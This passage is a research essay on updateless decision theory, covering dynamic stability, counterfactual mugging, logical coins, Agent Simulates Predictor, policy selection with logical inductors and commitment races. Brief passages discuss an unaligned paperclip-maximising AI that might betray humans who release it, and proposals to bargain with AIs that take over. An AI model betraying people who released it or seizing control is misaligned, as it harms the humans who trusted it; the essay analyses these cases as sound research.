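Soto claims that complete updatelessness is the only dynamically stable option. He calls a decision theory dynamically stable if the ability to make commitments never improves its results. He doesn't recommend complete updatelessness, because it permanently ties the agent to its prior.

This seems right as a claim about all possible problems. If an agent updates on a partition with at least two cells it considers possible, Omega can ask for a small sum in one cell and offer a large enough prize in another that the agent will want to bind itself before it knows which cell is actual. But an agent deciding whether to rewrite itself only has to consider the problems it might still face. If it already knows which cell is actual, or expects no such offers, the mere possibility of such a problem is no reason to change.

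A sophisticated chooser never abandons a plan, because it only plans what it expects to do, so it is dynamically consistent in one ordinary sense. One could therefore object that Soto's definition simply favours resolute choosers. But a sophisticated chooser isn't reflectively stable, because if it could rewrite itself before the toss, it would pay to become an agent that hands over the $100.

Complete updatelessness might not be stable either. Demski's worry about agents with nearly arbitrary starting beliefs suggests replying to Soto that an agent with a broad, ignorant prior may rewrite itself anyway. Suppose $100 is behind one of ten doors, and the prior favours none of them. An agent that can only compare fixed choices expects $10. It would do better to become an agent that studies the doors, updates on what it finds and then chooses.

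This gives UDT 1.1 no reason to rewrite anything. "Study the doors, then open the right one" is a policy, so UDT 1.1 has already considered it. The reply works only for agents that can't compare all their policies, which includes every agent anyone could build. Such an agent might want to update on the doors while staying updateless about any coins Omega might use. It would then have become partly updateless because that looked best under its own prior, but nobody has proved that it would stop modifying itself at that point.

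So Soto is right about ideal agents that might face any problem, but it is an open question whether any limited agent can be fully stable. This matters if we use stability to choose between decision theories. *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for people to work on tiling, treats stability as a severe requirement that rules out many otherwise attractive theories, if one is convinced that stability is important. If no agent we could build could meet this requirement, it would rule out too much, and we would have to ask how far each theory falls short.

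### Agents that distrust themselves

An agent that would gain from rewriting itself may still not do it, because it doesn't trust its later selves to cooperate. For example, someone may stay up late because they expect to waste tomorrow however well they sleep. If they are right, staying up isn't a mistake given what they expect, and they can repeat the pattern indefinitely.

We can make this precise with an agent that chooses once a day, forever. Each day it can work well (worth 2), work badly (worth 1) or do nothing (worth 0). All its daily selves want to maximize the same total, in which each day counts 0.9 times as much as the day before. Suppose each self works badly as long as every earlier self did, and otherwise does nothing. Working badly forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Working well today is worth only 2, because every later self would then do nothing. So today's self works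 badly, and its beliefs about its later selves are correct. If every self worked well, the total would be 20.

Rewriting a single later self doesn't help. If today's self works badly and forces tomorrow's self to work well, the total is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, because every self after that does nothing. Under the limit that Demski and colleagues place on modifications in their third theorem, this agent would therefore leave its later selves alone, although the theorem doesn't apply to this agent because the agent fails to coordinate. A rewrite that covered all its later selves at once would double its total.

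The pattern in this example depends on a threat that isn't credible unless something makes the agent carry it out, such as a fixed view of itself as unreliable. Once someone has broken the pattern, a self that is supposed to do nothing could gain 2 by working well instead, and the others would do nothing either way. But the two buttons show that an agent can get stuck without any threats, just by expecting the worst of itself.

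An updateful agent could get stuck in the same way before the coin lands. If the rewrite needs upkeep and the agent expects its later selves to neglect that upkeep, it won't pay $4,950 for the rewrite and may not pay anything. It then stays partly updateless because it doesn't expect a better design to last.

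## Whether updating breaks a bargain

An agent that updates might be backing out of a deal, even if it has no wish to rewrite itself. In the exchange about Earth and Htrae, the respondent worried that an AI would be reneging on a bargain with the Htraeans if it updated on X, which planet it is on. But it can renege only if there was an agreement in the first place.

### Whether there was an agreement

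A young AI that doesn't yet know X is a single agent. It can plan to hand over Earth, but planning to do something isn't promising to do it, and people often drop plans without wronging anyone. For the plan to be a deal, the parties would have to be the AI's two possible later selves, with the young AI agreeing on behalf of both. The Earthian self would then lose Earth under a deal it had no part in making.

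Even if we allow this, an agent that knows it will update on X still can't sign in good faith, because it expects its Earthian self to refuse. Nobody relies on its signature either, since the aliens predict the refusal and leave Htrae a ball of ice. That is a real loss by the Htraean self's values, but updating doesn't break a bargain, because nobody made one.

Suppose an agent sincerely plans to pay Omega but changes its mind after the coin lands tails. If Omega would have foreseen the change, it would have paid nothing on heads, so again nobody relied on the plan. If the plan would have fooled Omega, the heads self would have received its $10,000 anyway. That self loses nothing by the refusal and has no complaint, though Omega might. The charge that the agent reneges on its other self therefore seems to fail whether or not Omega predicts accurately. This leaves the original trade argument,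 that an agent of this kind misses bargains it would have liked to make.

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) gives the best-known argument that it is rational to keep agreements even when breaking them would bring more gain. Gauthier compares people who always maximise their own gain with people who keep agreements with others they expect to do the same. The second group does better if people can judge each other's dispositions well enough, because its members are let into agreements that exclude the first group. This is close to the reason for being an agent that pays Omega.

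But Gauthier's later test, in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), distinguishes these cases. Roughly, an agent should carry out a plan if it can expect to do better by continuing than it would have done had it never adopted the plan. Suppose two farmers agree to help each other with the harvest, and each loses 1 by helping and gains 5 by being helped. The farmer who is helped first ends up 4 better off after returning the help than without the agreement, so they should return it. A self that pays in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma also passes, since it ends up $9,900 ahead. The tails self in the original mugging ends up $100 behind, and Earth's AI loses a utopia worth 10, so neither would have to carry out the plan.

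Taken strictly, the test would also excuse someone from paying a bet they had lost, which seems too lenient. But someone who lost a bet did place it, and, unlike the tails self, they had a counterpart who would have paid them if they had won.

### Binding a later self

Derek Parfit's example of the Russian nobleman, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is about whether an earlier self can bind a later one with different values. A young socialist in the nineteenth century expects to inherit large estates and plans to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, and tells her that if he later begs her to, she should regard him as someone else. In middle age, he asks her to consent. She may reasonably think that she made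 her promise to the young man, and that the middle-aged man can't release her from it.

The example makes it plausible that someone can owe something to an earlier self whose values have disappeared. But the wife owes it, not the middle-aged man. He is breaking no promise, and the law stops him from keeping the land. The young man knows his values and wants to entrench them, whereas a young AI that doesn't know X gives weight to both of its possible later selves. A closer parallel would be a student who can't tell whether he will become a socialist or a landowner at heart, and who signs away half of the estate in either case.

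It is harder to say what holds the later self to the plan when there is no wife or court to do so. The question came up in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, a 2024 essay by Matolcsi. He proposes that if humanity keeps control of its future, it should reward the AIs that would have spared us had they taken over, giving them perhaps ten planets for each one they would have left us. He wanted to commit to this in advance because he expected to lose interest once he and his friends were safe.

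Dai objected that such a commitment is "essentially just one agent yelling at another agent" to do something it doesn't want to do. A child might vow to spend all the money they ever earn on comic books and action figures, and the adult would ignore it. Matolcsi replied that the adult would probably keep a solemn childhood vow to spend one hundred-millionth of their fortune on action figures. Dai countered that the adult would barely notice such a sum because an extra dollar means little to the rich, but people who could turn every planet into something they valued would notice the loss of each one.

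Another commenter asked why Dai's later self would then follow UDT when doing so wasn't beneficial. Dai answered that he no longer fully endorses UDT, and that if his later self did follow something like it, this would be because that self thought it right, regardless of what the earlier self had committed to. On this view, the earlier agreement has no force of its own, so the tails self wouldn't be reneging if it refused to pay. But we also lose one easy explanation of why it should pay, which is that its earlier self agreed to.

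### Wronging a self that never exists

The Htraeans in chantiel's example exist, so Earth's AI can at least leave them worse off than they might have been. After an ordinary coin lands tails, there is no heads self to be worse off. Few people think they wrong the children they never have, and the heads self is similar. We may owe something to the dead, but they lived and could ask us for promises.

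Anthony DiGiovanni, who also commented on Matolcsi's essay, says he cares only about the real world. He thinks people usually justify acting as if unreal worlds mattered by appealing to a norm that earlier and later selves should agree, and he sees no independent reason to accept that norm. Dai found this position puzzling and asked why, if there is only one real world and only it matters, an earlier self would ever want to overrule a later self who knows more about which world that is.

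DiGiovanni answered with Parfit's hitchhiker, a case in which a driver finds you dying in the desert and takes you to town only if he predicts that you will pay him at the cash machine there. In the desert, you are better off if he predicts that you will pay, but once you reach the machine, you are better off keeping your money. Your incentives have changed because you now know that you survived, even though your values are the same. This answers Dai's question, since an earlier self can have a good reason to restrict a later self's choices. But the case gives the later self no reason to act as if its choices were restricted when they aren't.

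### Learning too much to sign

Learning a fact can prevent a bargain without anyone breaking one. Jack Hirshleifer showed in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971) that public information can make everyone worse off ex ante if it arrives before they have insured each other. Suppose a flood will destroy one of two farmers' crops, with equal probability, and the other crop will be worth 100. If each farmer's utility is the square root of what they get, their expected utility is 0.5 × √100 = 5 without insurance and √50, or about 7.1, if they agree to split the surviving crop. But if an accurate forecast comes out before they sign, the farmer whose field will stay dry has no reason to sign, and each farmer's ex ante expected utility falls back to 5.

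That farmer hasn't broken any agreement. If the two had signed first, the forecast would have done no harm, and refusing to share would have been a breach. An AI that learns X the moment it is switched on is like the farmer who hears the forecast early. But the farmers can fix the problem by signing sooner or asking the forecaster to wait, while an AI that has always known X never had a chance to sign before learning it. The farmers also gain from sharing only because they dislike risk, whereas Omega's game has a positive expected value even for an agent that doesn't mind risk, since Omega adds money from outside.

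A similar question is whether civilisations that survive building powerful AI would spend resources to rescue those that don't. Nate Soares, who helped develop functional decision theory, the relative of UDT that MacAskill criticised, compared the doomed civilisations to a lifelong smoker with a large tumour in his throat who asks to join an insurance pool against cancer. The others can see the tumour and will turn him down, so he has to rely on their charity. Soares's opponent replied that everyone would have wanted to join the pool at the age of ten, before anyone had started smoking. Both points seem right, because the bargain was worth making at ten but nobody made it then.

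### Agreements that survive what people learn

Other results in economics seem to favour keeping the bargain more. Bengt Holmström and Roger Myerson study groups whose members each have private information, called their type, in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (1983). A decision rule fixes what the group does for every combination of types. They call a rule durable if the members, each knowing their own type, would never unanimously vote to replace it. Halevy cites their paper in *The possibility of speculative trade between dynamically consistent agents* (2004) as one of the sources of a related "no-trade" result. Under that result, if no other contract would have been better for everyone ex ante, private information can't lead rational people with ordinary expected-utility preferences to agree on a different one later.

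A bargain can therefore still hold after people learn what they didn't know when they made it, because changing it takes everyone's consent. If repealing the policy of handing over Earth required a unanimous vote, the Htraeans would block the repeal, however much Earth's AI wanted it. But Earth's AI can drop the policy without their consent. Likewise, nobody can block a refusal in the mugging, because the only self that could object doesn't exist.

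Halevy shows that, without a vote, a bargain isn't always safe even if an agent still takes the other branches into account after it learns the facts. Alice and Bob have a contract that gives outcome b in each of two states. Alice's first choice is a in one state and b in the other, her second is b in both, and her last is a in both. Bob's first choice is a in both, and his second is b in both. Alice then learns which state is actual, while Bob doesn't. She is a resolute chooser, so she still counts the b that the contract would have given her in the other state. Switching to a in the actual state would therefore give her the mixture she likes best. She reasons the same way in either state, so she always offers Bob a contract that gives a in both, and he accepts, which leaves Alice with the contract she ranked last.

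Her mistake resembles that of UDT 1.0 with the red and green buttons. She chooses for one state while treating the other as fixed, although she would make the same switch there. This requires unusual preferences, since under ordinary expected utility a switch that is better in each state separately is better overall. So if an agent's preferences connect the branches, caring about every branch isn't enough to make it keep its bargains reliably, and it must evaluate the whole policy at once.

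### The lollipop-maximiser's demand

Richard Ngo, who has questioned how UDT treats values, describes a case in which someone does demand your resources. In world L, lollipops are easy to make and paperclips are hard. In world P, it is the other way round. You want only paperclips, and you are in L. An agent that wants only lollipops tells you that before it knew which world this was, it committed to giving all its resources to paperclip-maximisers in P, as long as they gave it all of theirs in L. It now asks you to hand over your resources.

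To see why UDT recommends handing over your resources, suppose that you and the lollipop-maximiser each have one unit, which makes 10 of the easier product or 1 of the harder one. If the worlds are equally likely beforehand and you keep your resources, you expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 paperclips. If whoever has the easier goal gets everything, you expect 0.5 × 20 = 10. The lollipop-maximiser gains just as much. More generally, if P has probability p, you expect 20p paperclips with the deal and 1 + 9p without it. The deal is therefore better for you when p is above 1/11, and better for the lollipop-maximiser when p is below 10/11.

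One reply to Ngo stressed this dependence on the prior, since there is no privileged way to assign probabilities to such worlds. The dependence matters if you would assign P a probability below 1/11, but many reasonable priors fall inside the range. One could also object that you never agreed to anything. The lollipop-maximiser made its commitment alone, and in L it could easily claim that it would have paid in P even if that were false. You have a reason to pay only if it would have paid in P and that payment would have depended on what you do now.

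Ngo's larger point is that an agent who pays here is being exploited for the benefit of worlds in which it cares about things that are easy to get. When a UDT agent goes back to an earlier state of knowledge to choose a policy, it usually keeps its present utility function. Ngo finds this suspicious, because an agent that doesn't know who or where it is shouldn't know what it cares about either. He first considered having the earlier agent serve all the utility functions it might later have, but there is no standard way to add up the utilities of different agents. He then proposed that the agent also go back to its earlier preferences, including preferences about how its values should change. That earlier agent would choose both a policy and a method for learning values.

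Someone objected that this adds nothing new, because once the agent has chosen the method, its results are just further observations, and ordinary UDT can respond to them. The critic also worried that such an agent would take every deal its prior favoured, including absurd ones. Ngo replied that paying in some cases doesn't commit the agent to paying in all of them. If an agent that wanted to maximise pain pointed out that pain was easier to produce than pleasure and asked for everything you had, it would be mad to agree. He didn't say what separates the two cases, but his proposal suggests the difference could be that the earlier preferences give some weight to lollipops and none to pain.

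Another reply defended the older view that an agent's preferences never change and that going back to an earlier state of knowledge is a way to preserve them. On this view, an agent that acquires a new utility function has malfunctioned.

The separate maximisers can each see that they gain by counting their own product, 10 against 5.5, without anyone having to say how many lollipops are worth a paperclip. If they were instead two possible later selves of one agent, the agent would need that exchange rate to calculate a total.

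### Bargaining later

Updating on X may matter less if the agent can still make bargains afterwards. The person who replied to chantiel found partial updatelessness more appealing for this reason, and suggested that choosing whether to update is partly choosing how much bargaining to leave until later. A young AI can bargain without extra effort because it is the common past of both later selves, whereas the later selves must each recognise the reasoning they still share.

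Suppose two AIs on different planets have each updated on where they are, and each can give up 1 unit so that the other planet gains 5. If giving raises the probability that the other AI also gives by d, it is worth 5d − 1, which is positive if d is above 0.2. Two AIs that know they reason in exactly the same way have d = 1, so both give. (This treats one's own choice as evidence about the other's, which a causal decision theorist wouldn't accept.) Douglas Hofstadter called this idea superrationality, and Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* extends it to civilisations in distant parts of a large universe. Oesterheld argues that if we take their values into account, it becomes more likely that they do the same for us.

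Deferring doesn't recover every bargain. In chantiel's original case, the Htraean AIs exist but have nothing to give Earth, so once Earth's AI has updated, it has no reason to hand anything over. If a coin has landed once, the tails self has nobody to bargain with, and the heads self would have had nothing to offer it anyway. Any gain has to come from what the agent was already disposed to do.

| Case | Do both selves exist? | Who can benefit whom? | Can the bargain wait? |
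|---|---|---|---|
| Two planets with gifts in both directions | Yes | Each can benefit the other | Yes, if each recognises the other's reasoning |
| Earth and Htrae | Yes | Only Earth can benefit Htrae | No |
| Counterfactual mugging | No | Only tails can benefit heads | No |
| Counterfactual prisoner's dilemma | No | Each can benefit the other | Yes, if the agent decides alike on heads and tails |

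As the last case shows, the other self doesn't have to exist. For an agent that has updated, it matters more whether each self benefits the other.

### Better terms for the agent that knows its values

The respondent found it odd that an AI that knows it cares about Earth keeps Earth, while one that is still unsure which planet it is supposed to care about gives Earth away. An AI that is better at identifying its own utility function seems to get a better bargaining position, even though it has nothing more to offer.

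Much of the oddity disappears when we look at both branches. The AIs on Htrae can be just as sure of their values, and they get a ball of ice. By chantiel's prior, that loss far outweighs what Earth gains. Certainty helps only the self that already has something worth keeping, just as seeing the lottery results before friends decide whether to share their prizes helps only the one with the winning ticket. Theories of bargaining such as John Nash's make this explicit by starting from the disagreement point, which is what each side gets without an agreement. Earth's AI would get a utopia, while the AIs on Htrae would get nothing.

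The people of Earth still have a reason to want an AI that is sure of its values, because the outcome favored them. Before it learns X, the AI would have a reason to want the opposite.

### Parties with nothing to offer

Soares argues that agents using UDT or its relatives owe nothing to parties that can't affect how well they do. In his example, a being called Omicron puts $1 million in one box and $1,000 in another, regardless of what it expects the agent to do. The agent takes both boxes, because leaving one behind would gain it nothing. In the usual Newcomb's problem, it should take one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time, because the better chance of the million then outweighs the lost $1,000. The agent takes whatever gets it more in both cases, so its choice to take one box isn't an act of cooperation.

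He applies this to people who hope that a powerful AI that wants only paperclips would leave them part of the universe in gratitude for being released. Suppose they can't tell whether it would keep such a bargain, so they guess that the chance is 50 per cent. They release it because a half chance of half the universe beats their other options. An AI that would betray them gets released too, and ends up with twice as many paperclips. The AI would have a reason to keep the bargain only if their decision depended on what this particular AI would do, rather than on a guess based on its general appearance.

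The Htraeans likewise have nothing to offer an AI that has updated on being on Earth, because nothing they do makes Earth better or worse. But this argument doesn't show that updating is right. Omega's payment depends on what the agent would do on tails, so Omega has plenty to offer an agent that still counts the heads branch. Soares thinks an agent should count it, and denies that this has anything to do with honouring commitments. He would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker because, when he stands at the cash machine and imagines not paying, he imagines dying in the desert.

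## Updating on logical facts but not on empirical ones

The agents in these bargains didn't know how a coin would land, which planet they were on or what they would come to want. An agent can also be unsure of something it already has the means to work out, such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is even. This is called logical uncertainty, and the agent could remove it by calculating but not by looking around. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the contrast with Alexei, who is playing a video game and is clever enough to hold the whole game in his mind. He may not know which game he is playing, which is an empirical matter, but he can't be unsure what each sequence of buttons leads to in any given game.

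Ordinary probability theory describes agents like Alexei. It assigns probability 1 to everything that follows from what an agent is certain of, so an agent certain of the axioms of arithmetic should also be certain of every digit of pi. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm for agents that don't know all the logical consequences of their beliefs. The algorithm assigns probabilities to logical statements and improves them as it runs.

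The most common kind of partly updateless agent keeps its prior over coin tosses but updates on whatever it proves or computes. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives a reason for this difference. A UDT agent uses observations only to find out where it is among the possible worlds, and it evaluates policies across all of those worlds. But it can learn by calculation what the worlds are like, or that some of them were never possible. An agent that computes a digit to be odd but still cares about a world where that digit is even seems to care about something that could not exist.

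### A predictor weaker than the agent

Such an agent gets into trouble in Agent Simulates Predictor, the version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can out-think the predictor. The computer scientist Gary Drescher came up with it. With the usual $1,000 in one box and a possible $1,000,000 in the closed one, the agent reasons as follows:

1. It retraces the predictor's reasoning and finds out what the predictor expects.
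2. It accepts what it has computed, so it treats the contents of the closed box as settled.
3. If the box is full, taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If the box is empty, taking both brings $1,000 instead of nothing.
4. So it takes both.

The predictor foresees that the agent will take both boxes and leaves the closed box empty, so the agent gets $1,000. Keeping a prior over coin tosses doesn't help, because the problem doesn't involve any coin tosses.

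*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* describes a formal model by Vladimir Slepnev. The agent searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and has time to find very long ones. The predictor uses the stronger axioms of set theory but can only search short proofs. The agent first looks for a proof that some action brings $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, and so on down, and acts on the first proof it finds. If the predictor fills the box, the agent can prove this by retracing the predictor's search, and therefore proves that taking both boxes brings $1,001,000. If the predictor leaves the box empty, the agent proves that taking both boxes brings $1,000. The predictor finds a short proof in set theory that the agent takes both boxes in either case.

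The result changes if the agent and the predictor swap methods. The agent can now search only short proofs, so it can't retrace the predictor's search. But its stronger axioms let it prove that the predictor will predict it correctly. It finds no way to get $1,001,000, proves that taking one box brings $1,000,000, and takes one box. So an agent can do worse because it has enough computing power to check the prediction.

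One commenter pointed out that in the losing version, the agent can't prove from its axioms that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so perhaps it should take both boxes. This is a fair point about the formal model, but the agent in Drescher's version could trust the predictor completely and still follow the four steps.

### The logical coin

Agent Simulates Predictor is one of Demski's all-upside cases, since an agent that ignored the prediction would be richer in the situation it is actually in. The mixed-upside case is harder to accept. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov replaces Omega's coin with the 10,000th digit of pi, with even standing for tails and odd for heads. Omega has found that the digit is 8, so it asks for the $100. An agent that thinks odd and even are equally likely wants to pay, but it refuses once it has calculated the digit and updated.

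*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* shows that the trade argument carries over to logical facts. Suppose an AI can't yet calculate the digit but has to write a program that will play this game and will have time to calculate it. The AI collects the winnings, and its only choice in the game is whether the program pays. Choosing "pay" is the same as accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, so an AI that would take this bet must write a program that pays. If the program is its own later self, the AI wants that self not to update on the digit. The argument requires only that there is a time when the agent doesn't know X and is willing to bet on it, so X doesn't have to be an empirical fact.

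But a program that has done the calculation may see no more reason to pay than if Omega asked for $100 because 2 + 2 = 4. The essay describes the conclusion that the program should still pay as startling, since it would commit an AI permanently to the probabilities its makers first gave to mathematical statements. The argument for paying covers only facts that the agent was once unsure of, because an agent that has always known that 2 + 2 = 4 has no earlier self that would have bet on it. This limit helps less than it seems to, because a digit that is hard for the agent to calculate today may later be as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

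The line between logical and empirical facts is also less sharp than it looks. One commenter imagines a safe that holds an empirical fact and opens with a combination the agent can work out. Not knowing what is in the safe feels just like not knowing the combination. An agent could also look up the digit in a printed table instead of computing it. If it stays updateless about what it sees but accepts what it computes, it will pay Omega after reading the table and refuse after checking the table's arithmetic. An agent that knew exactly how a coin left someone's thumb could calculate how it would land. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that there is no sharp division between logical truths and truths about the world. A designer might still find a division that was good enough in practice.

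### What if the digit were different?

When the coin is a digit, Omega has to work out what the agent would do if a false mathematical statement were true. Nesov illustrates this with the 10,001st digit, which is 5. Since 5 is odd, Omega has to decide whether to pay the prize, which depends on what the agent would do if the digit were even. Running the agent's program won't show this, because the program will calculate the digit and get 5. Nesov's Omega therefore edits the program by reversing the result of the step that tests whether the digit is odd, then runs the rest. An agent that hands over money only for odd digits would pay in the unedited run but not in the edited one, so Omega gives it no prize.

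This works well enough if the program has one identifiable step that tests the digit. One critic asked whether Nesov would also pay if Omega's coin were the fact that 0 is even. Nesov sees a difference of degree, in that much more of an agent's thinking depends on that fact, so Omega would have to change far more of it. Another commenter asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Someone who multiplies digit by digit gets 38, but someone who works in binary may never use 3 × 3. The answer depends on the method, so two agents that always agree about real arithmetic may disagree about what follows from a false arithmetical claim.

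One respondent concluded that what an agent would do if the digit were even has no objective answer, and that Omega's answer depends on Omega's own program. An agent that knew this program would rewrite itself to produce the answer that earned the prize. What the agent would do if someone told it that the digit was even does have an objective answer. Dai suggested another way to make sense of Nesov's game. When an agent calculates that the digit is even, it may not know whether the digit really is even or Omega has edited the calculation. It can then pay for much the same reason as an agent that might be in a simulation, without believing that the digit could have been different.

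*Doubts about Updatelessness*, which grew out of a discussion with Demski, describes two agents that both know the true digit, in a case where that digit is the kind on which Omega pays out. The first agent calculates the digit in many obscure ways that Omega's edit misses, so it still knows the true digit in the edited run. It therefore recognises that the case is unreal and hands over money that it won't really lose. The second calculates the digit in one obvious way, so in the edited run it believes the false digit and refuses to pay. Omega rewards only the first agent. This penalises the second for how it calculates, so the problem is unfair in the sense that the tiling theorems exclude.

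Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* discusses two ways to give such false suppositions a definite meaning, one based on graphs of what depends on what and the other on searching for proofs. Commenters on the logical coin proposed a simple rule of the second kind. A false statement implies everything, so when the digit is odd, "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" both have proofs. Under the proposed rule, Omega should go with whichever has the shorter proof. But if the digit is easy to calculate, both proofs may be short for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent, and it seems odd for the agent to lose $10,000 for such reasons.

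### A weak agent in charge of a stronger one

Even if we could settle what all these false suppositions mean, an agent ignorant of mathematics would still have to find the best policy. In *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*, Garrabrant argues that this is why updatelessness is easy for empirical facts and hard for logical ones. In the usual models, the agent knows all of logic from the start and learns only by observing. It can therefore choose a complete policy that it understands, and its later selves can follow it without thinking. If the agent is still learning logic, its later selves will be cleverer than it is. It can't list a response to everything they might prove, so it has to hand control to a complicated program whose behaviour it can't fully foresee. Garrabrant compares this to a human directing a more powerful AI.

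How much mathematics the agent knows at the start also matters. It needs enough to tell good policies from bad ones, but if it knows a lot, it may already know the digit.

### Letting an early stage choose the policy

Demski's proposal in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) is to choose the policy somewhere in between. It uses a logical inductor, the kind of algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues designed. A logical inductor works like a betting market in which simple programs trade on mathematical statements, and the prices serve as probabilities. The longer it runs, the better the prices get. Demski's agent takes four steps:

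1. It runs the inductor for a short time.
2. It considers a list of policies. Each policy is a program that will receive the inductor's later probabilities and output an action.
3. It picks the policy f with the highest value of E[u | π = f], calculated from the early probabilities.
4. It runs the inductor for the full time, gives the results to the chosen policy and does what the policy prescribes.

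This is the UDT 1.1 rule, with the early probabilities as the prior and the later ones as the observation. The agent's actions can depend on everything it computes, but it can't revise the policy that maps those results to actions.

In the mugging with a logical coin, the early stage can't calculate the digit, so it gives odd and even about equal probability and picks a policy of paying. The later stage then pays even though it knows the digit. If the early stage can calculate the digit, the agent will refuse. A shorter early stage would make the agent also pay when the digit is easier to calculate, but Demski warns that "you have to accept crazier possibilities", because the agent would then choose its policy before its beliefs had become sensible.

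The agent gets Agent Simulates Predictor right if the early stage is too short to work out the prediction and the predictor has time to retrace the early stage. The predictor will then know which policy the agent has chosen. The early stage can foresee this, so it chooses to take one box, and the agent gets $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. The agent can also exploit a predictor that fills the box whenever it is at least 95 per cent confident that the agent will take one box. The best policy is then to take both boxes almost one time in twenty, which adds nearly $50 on average.

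Demski still calls the method "a dirty trick", because it doesn't specify how long the early stage should be. In one of his examples, a creator runs an agent only if it will predictably plant flowers, which the agent dislikes doing but prefers to never existing. To get this right, the agent has to make its early-stage choice before it can infer that it exists, which is difficult if it starts out with facts about itself. The method also seems to fail in the Troll Bridge problem, where a troll blows up a bridge whenever the agent crosses it as an experiment. Demski sketches a proof, which he hadn't checked in detail, that the agent will come to believe that any crossing leads to an explosion, and so will cross only as an experiment. A shorter early stage would only delay this.

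The early choice is also final. Demski would prefer an agent that could keep reconsidering its policy and still be reflectively consistent, but he doubts that this method will produce one. Soto favours a version in which the early stage keeps learning, but much more slowly than the later stage. Such an agent might pay Omega for a long time and then change its mind. Soto's version seems closer to how people revise their principles, but it gives up full stability.

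Other attempts with logical inductors haven't removed the need to choose what to update on. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains that its agent was updateless about which logical theory it was in, when it should have been updateless about the results of computations. Soto and Demski built a framework that includes the gradual learning of logic, but Soto says it still left what to update on as a free parameter.

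### Facts that the predictor holds fixed

*Doubts about Updatelessness* suggests a more principled way to set this parameter. Suppose Omega's game uses a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the bit is 0, Omega asks the agent for $1. If the bit is 1, Omega gives the agent $2 if the agent would have paid on 0. Before choosing a policy, the agent can look at a clue that matches the bit 75% of the time. If the agent ignores the clue and always pays when asked, it expects 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. If it looks at the clue first, it will choose to pay only when the clue is 1, and it expects 0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625.

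This assumes that Omega leaves the clue unchanged when it imagines a different bit. Suppose Omega instead imagines a clue of 0 whenever it imagines a bit of 0. An agent that has updated on a clue of 1 gains nothing by being willing to pay, since Omega never considers what the agent does after that clue. After a clue of 0, paying is worth 0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.25. So the agent always refuses and gets nothing, while an agent that chose its policy before seeing the clue could still get at least $0.50.

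The essay proves more generally that learning a fact before choosing a policy can't lower the agent's expected reward if the fact stays the same in everything the predictor imagines. An agent should therefore update on every mathematical theorem except those that Omega pretends are false. The proof uses ordinary probabilities, so it doesn't strictly apply to logical inductors. But the result matches the earlier one about partitions, where updating did no harm as long as cross-branch effects stayed inside a cell. It also has the same drawback, because the agent needs to know in advance what the predictor will imagine.

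### Soto's trade-off

An agent often has to choose without knowing who will try to predict it. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto argues that it then faces a trade-off. Letting its actions depend on new information allows it to use that information, but also allows others to exploit the dependence. Knowing the trillionth digit of pi might help the agent in some situations and cost it money if it met Omega. If the digit's only use were to answer a question on a quiz show, the agent could commit to calculating it during the show and forgetting it afterwards. But agents rarely know all the uses of a fact in advance.

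Soto thinks situations like the logical mugging are common in bargaining, and illustrates this with the game of Chicken. Two players can each be aggressive or yield. If one is aggressive and the other yields, the aggressive player gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both are aggressive, each loses 10, and if both yield, neither gains or loses anything. A player who finds out what the other is doing and responds as well as possible will never lose 10. But an opponent who knows this will always be aggressive, so the responsive player loses 1.

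A player could instead commit to aggression before thinking about the opponent. If it believes the opponent will yield with probability q, its expected payoff from committing is 2q − 10(1 − q), which is better than losing 1 if q is above 0.75. Just thinking about the opponent can weaken the player's position, because it roughly reveals what the opponent will do. So each player has a reason to commit early. If each believes the other will yield with probability 0.9, each expects to gain 0.8 by committing, so both commit and lose 10. Soto calls this a commitment race.

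Yudkowsky objected that this makes updateless agents sound afraid of information. On his view, an updateless agent learns by responding to new information as its past self would have wanted, so it never needs to stay ignorant, and information can harm it only if someone punishes it for knowing things. Demski's agent supports this view, because it can calculate the digit in the mugging and still pay.

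Soto agreed and said he had caricatured updateless agents to make his essay easier to follow. But he thinks the trade-off remains, because an updateless agent still has to decide beforehand which of its actions will depend on which information. In Chicken, it can safely learn that its opponent has committed to aggression, but its prior has already determined whether it will yield on learning this. Two agents with different priors may both have decided not to yield. An agent also can't avoid the trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding what to use. If that decision depends on what it has learned, others can exploit the agent, and if it doesn't, the agent is still updateless.

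One commenter proposed an agent that updates on computations but not on observations. The commenter argued that such an agent always has a reason to think clearly, so commitment races don't get out of hand, and that it can still cooperate in realistic versions of Newcomb's problem. It would lose in logical muggings, but the commenter thought these were rare and that the agent could sometimes protect itself by committing in advance. Soto replied that the agent would have to choose those commitments before it had thought much, and that other agents might keep exploiting agents that update on logic.

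The commenter's first argument seems too strong. An agent that updates on computations has a reason not to calculate a digit that it expects Omega to use, and it would do better not to work out what a weak predictor expects. Its real advantage is that it never has to follow a policy it chose before it understood the relevant mathematics. How much this helps depends on how often the agent will meet predictors weaker than itself and how bad its early beliefs were.

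## Updating on which prior is right

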